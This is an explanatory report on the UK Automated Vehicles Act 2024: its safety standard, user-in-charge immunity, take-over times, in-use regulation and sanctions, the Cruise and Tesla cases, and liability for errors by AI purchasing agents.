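The statement of safety principles has two statutory aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, research for the government, points out that the first aim uses the legal benchmark for human driving.

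The Act allows ministers to aim higher than careful and competent, but the draft statement of June 2026 does not. The consultation paper that contains it, also titled *Automated vehicles*, sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver and describes that level through behaviour. Its ten principles mostly resemble what a driving examiner looks for. The car should:

- obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
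- stay under control;
- anticipate hazards;
- adapt to the road and the weather;
- behave predictably;
- improve safety for everyone, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group;
- take particular care around vulnerable people;
- respond to the emergency services;
- stay within its design limits;
- suit the territory where it operates.

The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce statistically meaningful results, and crash rates vary between types of road. Collision figures also arrive too late to help officials decide whether to authorise a new model. But officials can test a car's behaviour in simulation, on a track and on the road.

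Many respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. They argued that "careful and competent" is undemanding even for humans, and unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities also found that setting a higher standard could significantly increase public support for the technology.

In reply, the consultation paper argues that careful and competent driving is already better than average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Nobody has defined a higher standard, and respondents associated many of the same behaviours with one as with careful and competent driving. Draft international rules also use the careful and competent standard. The government fears that requiring more would delay deployment and its safety benefits.

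The argument about definitions is weaker than it looks, because the government did not find a clear definition of careful and competent driving either. The argument about delay is stronger, provided that the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Ministers can also raise the standard later with less parliamentary effort, because the first statement needs a vote in both Houses, while a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

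### The evidence from Waymo

The government's main evidence that self-driving cars are safer is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers. Waymo cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of January 2025, and the researchers compared their crash rate with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists.

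The main difficulty was that companies must report even trivial bumps involving self-driving cars, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures and looked separately at severe crashes, where under-reporting matters less. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later comparison, sorted the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

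Researchers outside the company have since reached a similar conclusion by another method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is based on reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars. The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Driverless Waymos had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This is a smaller reduction than 85%, but it covers crashes that were much less serious. The comparison still depends on mileage figures from Waymo, which was the only company to publish enough of them.

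Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is less precise than it sounds. Waymo's website gives a later figure of 92%, or 35 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. This implies about three crashes for Waymo and about 38 for human drivers. Two more Waymo crashes would have lowered the reduction to about 87%. However, the reduction has remained large as the mileage has grown. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported a 94% reduction over more than 220 million miles.

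The bigger problem for the British standard is that Waymo compared its cars with average drivers. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and a careful and competent driver would crash less often. The study also covers only one company on American city streets, and Teoh and colleagues point out that its driverless cars did not use motorways during the period. The study is good evidence for the Act's second aim, safer roads overall, but much weaker evidence for the first, matching careful and competent drivers.

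The draft principles would set a stricter standard for comparison. Any human data a company relies on should come from comparable places and represent sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. Waymo's published percentages would not meet this standard.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The transport technology industry supported the draft in ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). By mid-November there was no sign that ministers had laid the final statement before Parliament.

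## When is the human user responsible?

If a company is legally responsible for how the car drives, it would be unfair to prosecute the person in the driving seat for the same thing. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects her under certain conditions, which she should know before she takes her attention off the road.

### The immunity

Under section 47, the user-in-charge (the person who could control the car but is not doing so) commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself. If it speeds, runs a red light or kills someone by driving dangerously, she is not guilty of the offence a driver would have committed. The immunity also covers the car's signals and lights, and penalty charges such as those for using a bus lane.

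The immunity can also protect the user after she has taken the wheel. Suppose the car approaches a junction much too fast, and she takes control two seconds before it reaches the stop line. She brakes hard but still crosses on red. Although she was driving at that moment, the offence resulted from what the car did earlier, so she is immune unless her own driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the offence. Under the Act, courts must judge her driving "in the circumstances", and they will have to decide how much allowance to make for someone who was reading two seconds earlier.

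The immunity covers only criminal liability, so the motorcyclist in the earlier example could still sue the user for negligence. He would have little reason to, since the insurer pays him without proof of fault. Separate rules apply to the user's claim for her own injuries.

### What she must still do

Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver under all other legislation. The government's call for evidence lists the main consequences. She must stay awake and in the driving seat, and hold the right licence. She commits an offence if she is over the limit for alcohol or drugs, however well the car drives. She may watch a film on the car's built-in screen but may not use her mobile phone.

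A user-in-charge who climbs into the back loses that status and the immunity that comes with it. Section 49 still imposes a driver's duties on her until someone else takes charge or the self-driving feature is disengaged.

The user also has to check the car before letting it drive. Section 54 makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the self-driving feature was switched on. A bald tyre or thick snow over the sensors might qualify, but a hidden software fault would not. The maximum sentences are the same as for using a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator, up to life in prison if the vehicle's condition causes a death.

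Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations. The table shows how they might work in practice.

| What happens | Is she immune? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The car speeds while she watches a film | Yes | The car was driving itself |
| The car parks on double yellow lines and she goes shopping | No | She chose to leave it there |
| The car enters a charging zone and nobody pays | No | Tolls and road charges remain her responsibility |
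| A fault lets the feature engage on a road where it is not authorised, and the car speeds | Yes | She did not tamper with the car |
| She tampers with the car to make the feature work on that road, and the car speeds | No | She deliberately interfered with the equipment |
| The car demands that she take over, she ignores it, and an offence follows after the time runs out | Usually no | The transition period has ended |

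She is also protected if the government suspends the car's authorisation overnight and she could not reasonably be expected to know.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

The last row of the table covers the difficult case. A transition demand gives the user a set period in which to take control. Section 7 requires ministers to make rules designed to ensure that this period is long enough for her to prepare and take control, but it does not specify a length.

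*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the usual benchmark by requiring that users get at least ten seconds to take over after a transition demand. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. A broader UN regulation on automated driving followed in June 2026 (UN News, 2026), but its draft left manufacturers to justify their own figure. The British government has asked whether it should set a minimum, and whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user.

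Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph detects that roadworks have removed the lane markings ahead. If Britain adopted the ten-second minimum, the car would cover about 310 metres in that time.

| Time after the demand | What the car must do | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Alert her in a way she can perceive, and switch off the film | The company |
| 0 to 10 seconds | Keep driving itself safely and legally | The company |
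| 6 seconds, if she takes over then | Give her control | The user, except for the results of what the car did earlier |
| 10 seconds, if she has not taken over | Alert her that the period has ended | Potentially both |
| After 10 seconds | Deal safely with her failure to respond, normally by stopping | Potentially both, but not the user if the offence results from the car's failure to do this |

After ten seconds, the user and the company can both be responsible, because the user has lost her general immunity and the company is still responsible for any traffic infraction the car commits with the feature engaged.

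Under the exception for a car that fails to deal safely with an unresponsive user, the user is immune if the car carries on into the roadworks and hits someone, even if she was asleep. She is at more legal risk if the car stops safely, as it should, because it might stop where stopping is an offence. A prosecutor could then argue that she committed the offence by failing to take over.

A transition demand can also pass on an order from the police. If an officer signals the car to stop, the car may immediately tell the user about the order and demand that she take over. The order binds her as soon as she takes control or the transition period ends, whichever comes first.

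### Who must prove what

Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of their case, but under section 51 a user who relies on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had ended. If she argues instead that the car did not deal safely with her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecutor must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

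The car's log could settle most of these cases, but the user doesn't control it. Oddly, the government's list of events to record omits transition demands, even though a user's defence may depend on one. UN Regulation 157 does require a data store that can show the interactions between the system and the driver, so cars approved under it should have useful records. The user still needs a quick and cheap way to get them, because few people will hire an expert to contest a speeding fine.

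### How quickly do people take over?

Whether ten seconds is fair depends on what people can do in that time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time ran from an alert, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds.

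Drivers need more time than it takes to touch the brake, because they also have to work out where the other vehicles are and what to do about them. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers' suggested periods for taking over ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten experiments where they could make the comparison, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to act, and the suggested periods averaged 8.65 seconds, which left drivers another 6. Ten seconds is a little more than that average, but the researchers in one experiment recommended 15.

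In most studies, a minority of drivers also take much longer than the rest, and Liang and colleagues warn that a period based on the average could put them in danger. But a period can also be too long, because drivers may treat a very early demand as a false alarm. The review therefore favours a period that adapts to the driver and the road, using cameras and sensors to estimate how long the driver will need. That fits the wording of section 7 quite well, since the period must be long enough for "the user-in-charge", who may not be an average driver.

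What the user was doing also affects how long they take to resume control. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds, which supports keeping the ban on mobile phones. But a driver also has to put down a paperback, which, unlike the car's screen, doesn't switch off automatically. In a few studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when they could hear or feel an alert than when they could only see it. This is useful for designers because section 7 requires particular regard for disabled users, and a deaf driver could respond to a vibrating seat. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer analysis of 51 studies, found that alerts cut take-over times by 64.7%.

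People will probably be worse at taking over on the road than they are in experiments. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants know that a demand to take over is likely. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, each person experienced nine take-overs, and every demand came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. An owner might go months without one. Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster on their second take-over, which is a good argument for training users. The government has asked whether it should require such training.

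However, the longest average in the 2019 analysis, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had little reason to hurry, so it does not show that they need that long.

Ten seconds therefore looks defensible as a minimum for someone who is awake and watching a screen, but it would be a poor basis for letting users sleep. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* studied that possibility with a simulated car that reclined the seat for sleeping and gave people 30 seconds to take over.

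### Does blame still fall on the nearest person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of a bad handover rule in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even when the operator had little real control, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

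One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had done most of their flying, leaving them with little practice, and then returned control when the aircraft was hardest to understand.

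The 2024 Act addresses much of this argument. It protects the user while the car is driving itself, and from the consequences of a handover that comes too late for a careful driver to respond. It also makes a named company responsible instead.

The transition demand is the weak point in the user's immunity, because the company's software determines when to issue one. A cautious company might program the software to issue demands whenever it is slightly uncertain, and each demand starts a transition period, after which the user can lose immunity. The company's gain from this is limited because the vehicle must keep driving safely until the period ends and cope if the user does nothing. Regulators would still be wise to count the demands.

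Safety drivers in cars that are not authorised, such as those now sitting in Uber and Wayve's London taxis, would also have no immunity under section 47 of the Act. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Holding safety drivers responsible is easier to justify because they are there to watch the road, but it is hard to watch a machine well when it rarely fails.

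### When the car is only assisting

Most cars that steer themselves today have driver assistance, which controls the speed and steering while the driver watches. Under the UN regulation on these systems, available from EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible because the system does not completely take over the driving. The driver cannot count on a useful warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations beyond their systems' limits, where the take-over warnings came about half a second before the cars left their lanes.

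*Benavides v Tesla* concerned a driver who stopped watching the road. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, and the trial judge upheld it in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

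The jury held both McGee and Tesla responsible. According to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), it assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla, which owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued at trial that McGee was solely to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, partly by naming it Autopilot.

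Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups also object that the verdict would impose a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Three state attorneys general want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million.

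In Britain, McGee would have had no immunity, because his car was not authorised to drive itself. He could have faced prosecution for causing death by dangerous driving. His insurer would have had to compensate the victims in full and could then have sought a contribution from Tesla, but only by proving negligence or a defect.

### Selling assistance as self-driving

Looking away from the road is lawful in an authorised car but may be a serious crime in an unauthorised one that looks almost identical. Drivers need to know which kind they have, so the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two marketing offences.

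Section 78 lets ministers reserve particular words and symbols for authorised vehicles. From January 2027, a business that uses a reserved word to sell drivers an ordinary car, or equipment for one, will commit an offence unless an exception applies. It will have a defence if no one could reasonably have understood the word to refer to automation.

Section 79 is broader than a list of reserved words, which companies could easily avoid. It prohibits marketing that is likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A video of someone asleep at the wheel could break this rule without using any reserved words. The company cannot defend itself by proving that the car can drive itself, because the Act treats unauthorised vehicles as unable to do so. It has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to prevent the confusion.

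Both offences carry up to two years in prison. Directors can be personally guilty if they agreed to the offence or their neglect led to it. A business can commit either offence from anywhere in the world, so an American executive's post promoting a car to British drivers could be enough. A website that merely carries the manufacturer's advertisement has a defence if it had no reason to suspect an offence. A dealer cannot use that defence, because it supplies the cars.

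These offences address the stage before a crash, when a driver is deciding how far to trust the car, and would not have compensated the Benavides family.

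## Who must keep checking that the vehicle is safe?

A car that passes the self-driving test can later fail it, even if its owner changes nothing. For example, the company responsible for it may send out new software, or a council may install a type of traffic light that the software handles badly. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* therefore provides for checks throughout the car's life and divides them between the company, the operator of any driverless journey and the government.

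### Who watches what

The authorised self-driving entity must make sure the car keeps passing the test for as long as the car is authorised. Cars often last 15 years, and a company may lose interest in a model long before then. The government's call for evidence therefore suggests checking that the company can afford software and security updates for the car's whole life, and any penalties. The company might prove this with a bank balance, an overdraft or an insurance policy.

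The no-user-in-charge operator has to monitor only its own journeys. If a driverless taxi stalls on a level crossing, the operator must notice and deal with it, while the authorised self-driving entity must find out whether other cars with the same software would stall there too.

The government must check the whole fleet as well as individual incidents. Section 38 requires the Secretary of State to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, compare it with the safety principles and publish a report every year. Section 39 requires arrangements for identifying incidents that might justify a sanction, investigating their causes and deciding whether to act. The government calls this checking, and the sanctions that can follow, in-use regulation. Ministers have a lot of freedom in how they do it, because the arrangements only have to be ones the Secretary of State "considers effective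 and proportionate".

The yearly reports will provide little evidence about deaths for some time. Roughly 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year, over about 330 billion vehicle miles. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 10,000 miles would cover 40 million miles, with about 0.2 deaths expected at the national rate, so a year without a death would prove almost nothing about the fleet's safety. The assessment will have to rely on more common events, such as near misses and traffic infractions, and the companies will hold most of those records.

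### A faulty update

In a hypothetical example, a company is the authorised entity for 4,000 privately owned cars. On a Monday night it sends them an update meant to make left turns smoother. At some junctions, a green arrow lets traffic turn left while the main light stays red. After the update, a car going straight on sometimes responds to the arrow and drives through the red light.

If the software wrongly classifies a signal as green, the car's log shows a lawful crossing, so the company may be the last to find out about the fault. The call for evidence asks how a company might determine that its car has committed an infraction, which is hard with this sort of fault. Users repeatedly grabbing the wheel at the same few junctions would be a better clue than the car's own record of the light.

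Outsiders may notice a problem sooner. Section 40 lets ministers require the police, councils and highway authorities to report incidents, though only those they learn about in their normal work. Members of the public can also complain. By Thursday, for example, the police might have camera images of six cars running red lights, and a reply from every owner saying that the car was driving itself.

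The Act allows ministers to use the authorisation requirements to make the company report these infractions, but does not itself impose that duty. The government expects companies to include infractions in their regular reports. Until ministers write the requirements, nobody knows how quickly a company would have to report infractions such as running six red lights.

The regulator can now send the company an information notice under section 17, demanding the test results for the update and a list of the cars that have it. An interview notice under section 18 requires the company to produce someone to answer questions, such as the engineer who approved the release, even if she lives in California and has no other connection with Britain. The interview can take place online. If the company ignores a notice, it commits an offence, and a magistrate can issue a warrant to search its premises.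 But the regulator can only send these notices to authorised entities and licensed operators. If a separate firm made the camera software, the regulator has to go through the authorised entity to get information about it.

The regulator can act to protect the public before it has the answers. Under section 8, it can suspend or temporarily vary an authorisation as soon as it suspects an infraction and intends to investigate. Here, it might be enough to vary the authorisation so that the feature can be used only on motorways, which have no such junctions.

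A suspension takes effect when the company receives the notice, unless the notice gives a later time. The timing needs care because hundreds of users may be watching films in moving cars when the notice arrives. Those who could not have known about the suspension keep their immunity, but they are still at risk from the fault that prompted it, such as misreading traffic lights. Section 9 therefore requires ministers to make rules that reduce the chance of people using a suspended feature unknowingly. The insurer seems to remain liable to victims during a suspension, because insurance is not among the purposes for which section 9 says a suspended car stops counting as authorised.

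By Friday the company has found the cause. The regulator issues a compliance notice under section 34, giving the company 24 hours to stop its cars from running these lights. The notice can specify the result and leave the method to the company, which makes sense because the company's engineers understand the software far better than officials do.

Meanwhile, a council has paid traffic officers to stand at two of the junctions for three days. The regulator can issue a redress notice under section 35 requiring the company to reimburse the council, because the Act counts public bodies with legal functions on the roads as road users for this purpose.

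If the company misses the 24-hour deadline, the regulator can fine it under section 36 and add a sum for each day the failure continues. The regulator could also have fined it for the red lights themselves, but without the daily addition. As a last resort, the regulator could permanently withdraw the authorisation.

The regulator will not usually go through all these steps. The government wants it to start with advice and warnings where it can, and to choose a sanction based on how serious the incident was, what caused it, whether it has happened before and the company's record. A motorist caught by the same camera would normally face penalty points or a course. Treating the company differently is defensible because one software correction can stop all 4,000 cars from repeating the mistake, which fining the company six times would not do. But people who were nearly hit may not be satisfied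 with an informal warning, and the regulator will need to publish what it did and why.

### How large could the fine be?

Ministers must set a maximum fine but have not yet done so. The call for evidence describes three models from other industries, which the table applies to two invented companies. One has a worldwide turnover of £2 billion, of which £50 million comes from the UK. The other is a start-up with a turnover of £1 million, all from the UK.

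| Model for the maximum | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of £2 million, as in the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 | £2 million | £2 million |
| 10% of turnover, as in the Gas Act 1986, if only UK turnover counts | £5 million | £100,000 |
| The same, if worldwide turnover counts | £200 million | £100,000 |
| £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as in the Data Protection Act 2018 | £80 million | £17.5 million |

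For the large company, the definition of turnover matters far more than the percentage. Turnover is also a poor guide to what a start-up can pay, because a self-driving company may have raised billions from investors before it sells anything. The data protection model deals with both problems. Its maximum fine could ruin a small company, but the regulator could impose much less.

### When should an update need fresh approval?

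The Act does not directly answer this question, and the call for evidence raises it without answering it. An authorisation can cover every car of a type, provided the official assessment applies equally to all of them. If a car's driving software has changed since the assessment, it is debatable whether the assessment still applies.

Requiring approval for every update would be dangerous as well as slow. While officials reviewed the fix, the company in the example would have to let its cars keep running red lights or stop them driving themselves. But if updates never needed approval, the authorisation would soon be based on software that no car was using.

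A company that wants its cars to drive at night, when the authorisation covers only daylight, needs the authorisation changed, but it can redesign a menu on the screen without approval. Changes to the learned software that interprets what the cameras see are harder to judge, because retraining it to do one thing better can make it worse at something else. The company could honestly have described its left-turn update as minor, so a rule based on the company's own view of a change's importance would have allowed the update without approval.

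It would be better to look at how the car drives after the change. The company could run every update through tests agreed with the regulator, submit the results and release the update to a small part of the fleet first. It would need fresh authorisation if the results fell below an agreed level, or if the cars were going to drive somewhere new. The regulator would have to add to the tests after each incident, since tests without any green arrows would have missed this fault too.

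UN Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to carry out software updates in a controlled, safe and auditable way. But it regulates the process, and a manufacturer can follow a good process and still release a bad update.

### What Cruise left out

Every step in the example relies on the company telling the truth. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the type of collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

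Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. According to the law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, the staff tried to play a video that showed it, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator.

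The omission concealed evidence of a fault that other cars with the same software probably shared. Another driver mainly caused the collision, so it revealed little about the self-driving system, but the car then drove off with someone underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to the state's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The penalties totalled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits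 and the public's trust did much more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Lying to the regulator

Section 24 of the 2024 Act would make it an offence for an authorised entity or licensed operator to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information when a rule or notice requires it. Both offences would also cover companies seeking either role. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to drive.

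The prosecutor does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions to avoid the offence. Cruise's written reports would probably have broken this rule. The meetings are harder to judge, because Cruise could have argued that it tried to show the whole video.

Anyone, including an engineer acting alone, who destroys or alters safety information to keep it from the regulator also commits an offence. The maximum sentence for all these offences is five years in prison.

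The maximum prison sentence rises to 14 years under section 25 if someone then dies or suffers serious injury. The missing information must have indicated a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind must have caused the harm. Suppose the company in the example discovers the red-light fault and leaves it out of a required report, and a car then runs one of these lights and kills a cyclist. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the regulator would have prevented the death if it had known about the fault. The aggravated offence would not apply if the cyclist had died because the car's brakes failed.

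It would not have applied to the pedestrian in San Francisco either, because her injuries came before the false reports. It could have applied if a second Cruise taxi had dragged someone before the regulator learned the truth.

A company cannot go to prison, so the long sentences matter only if prosecutors can charge individuals. The Act allows this in two ways. In the first, ministers can require each company to nominate a consenting person to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated person commits it too under section 26, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. The 14-year offence seems to cover her as well, because it applies to anyone who has committed the basic offence.

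Under section 27, senior managers are guilty only if they agreed to the company's offence or connived in it. This is oddly lenient compared with the rules on advertising, under which a director can go to prison if his neglect leads to a misleading advertisement for a self-driving car. If his neglect leads to a misleading safety report, he can go to prison only if he is also the nominated person. The nominated person therefore needs enough authority to make engineers answer her questions, because otherwise the company could appoint someone junior to take the blame.

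### Investigators who do not assign blame

The threat of prison discourages lying, but it can also make people reluctant to talk. Section 60 therefore requires the Secretary of State to appoint inspectors to find out why incidents happened. Under section 61, their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. The government is modelling them on the branches that investigate air, marine and rail accidents.

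Inspectors can investigate near misses, and incidents in which the self-driving car did nothing wrong. In the red-light example, the regulator would ask whether the company broke a rule. An inspector could also ask whether the position of the green arrow confuses other companies' cars, and recommend that the council move it. The council could refuse, since the recommendations are not binding.

Cooperation with the inspectors is compulsory, even though their investigations avoid blame. Inspectors can demand information from anyone, including the camera supplier that the regulator could not serve with a notice. They can interview a witness before the police do, and lying to them is a crime. In return, the government plans a "data-sharing firewall" that would stop the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. Inspectors could still use evidence the regulator had collected, so that companies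 would not have to supply it twice.

The drawback of the firewall is that if an inspector finds proof that the company hid the fault, the regulator has to find that proof again independently. The inspector can publish an urgent safety warning, so the regulator would at least know where to look.

People who talk to the regulator have less protection. Prosecutors generally cannot use an answer given under an information or interview notice against the person who gave it, but section 22 makes an exception for the information offences. If a nominated person admits that last month's report was false, prosecutors can therefore use her admission against her. She still has a strong reason to correct the report quickly, because it is a defence to the 14-year offence that the false information no longer had any significant effect on the risk by the time of the crash.

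The regulator could do more to encourage companies to be candid. The government's non-exhaustive list of factors for choosing a sanction does not include whether the company reported the problem itself. Adding prompt reporting would be an easy improvement.

Civil claims create another difficulty, because the 2024 Act leaves ministers to decide whether courts may use the new inspectors' reports. A report must not give an opinion on blame, but it may contain findings from which readers can infer it. An insurer trying to recover its money from the manufacturer would want to use a finding that nobody had tested the update at junctions with green arrows. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed an official air accident report as evidence in a negligence claim against a pilot. If courts may use the new reports, companies will send lawyers to the inspectors' interviews; otherwise,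 insurers and victims will have to pay experts to establish the same facts again.

### Who will do the work?

Two agencies will probably act as the regulator, though the division of work between them is still only a plan. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves new models, will also handle authorisation. According to the call for evidence, it is expected to share in-use regulation with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests and roadside checks.

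If a car turns out to be unsafe, the Vehicle Certification Agency may have to help decide whether its own authorisation was a mistake. The independent inspectors partly make up for this weakness, because they can criticise the approval process as well as the company.

The June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, suggests that the regulator might also use the safety principles when it decides whether to investigate or impose a sanction. That would be sensible, since the company would then have to meet the same standard before and after authorisation.

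Manufacturers will also have international reporting duties. According to UN News, the UN regulation of June 2026 requires them to have audited safety management systems and to keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform in use. The draft described by the British government provided for initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports, which in the UK would go to the Vehicle Certification Agency. The manufacturer and the authorised entity may be different companies, so one crash could produce two sets of reports. The government says it is trying to streamline the process.

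The UN regulation relies more on companies' safety systems and reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This suits software that changes every month, but it makes honest reporting even more important. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which would include the red-light update.

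### Can the regulator keep up?

Officials may not understand the software well enough to challenge the company. The call for evidence includes a question about what specialist knowledge investigators will need, and the agencies will have to compete for engineers with companies that pay much more. But the two agencies do know how to judge driving, and they have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behaviours for assessing self-driving cars, beginning with the pilots. An examiner can see that a car has run a red light without understanding its neural network, but finding out why it did so, and whether the correction will work, is much harder without outside experts.

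Relying on the company's data is a more serious problem, because the regulator cannot punish a company for hiding something that nobody else knows about. Police reports and traffic cameras help reveal collisions and cars running red lights, but they will not record most near misses. The regulator should therefore test some cars itself after major updates, without telling the company which junctions it will use.

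Companies may object to the cost. One serious crash could bring demands from the police, the regulator, the inspectors and several insurers. Section 43 also allows the government to charge companies fees that cover the cost of regulating them. A large manufacturer can absorb these costs more easily than a start-up with 50 shuttles. The government has not yet published an estimate of the total cost. It could reduce the burden by asking small fleets for fewer routine reports, but the duty to report serious faults should be the same for everyone, because a shuttle that runs red lights is just as dangerous in a small fleet.

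## Who is liable in Britain today when an AI agent causes harm?

Without a statute like the 2018 Act, anyone harmed by an AI agent must rely on the general law of contract, negligence and product liability. English courts have decided very few cases about AI. The fullest guide to how they would decide them is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It sets out how existing rules apply to accidental harm caused by AI.

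The Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, but courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes. The statement carries less weight in Scotland because Scottish courts apply their own private law.

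### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a hotel with 20 rooms tells its AI purchasing agent to order 40 towels. The agent orders 4,000, and the supplier's website accepts the order. Does the hotel have to pay?

A court would probably treat the AI agent as the means by which the hotel placed its order, much like a form on a website. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who makes contracts for somebody else. Courts have developed rules on when the other side can rely on that person's apparent authority, but those rules do not apply directly to software, which is not a person.

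Whether there is a contract depends on what the parties appear to agree to. If a reasonable supplier would have thought that the hotel wanted 4,000 towels, the hotel's private intention to buy 40 does not help it. The hotel can escape the contract if the supplier knew that the order was a mistake, and a sales clerk who noticed the size of the hotel might well have known. But the supplier's software accepted this order without anyone at the supplier considering it.

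In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts in such a case. Both sides used software to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's software sold at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and, when B2C2 sued, argued that they were an obvious mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken them.

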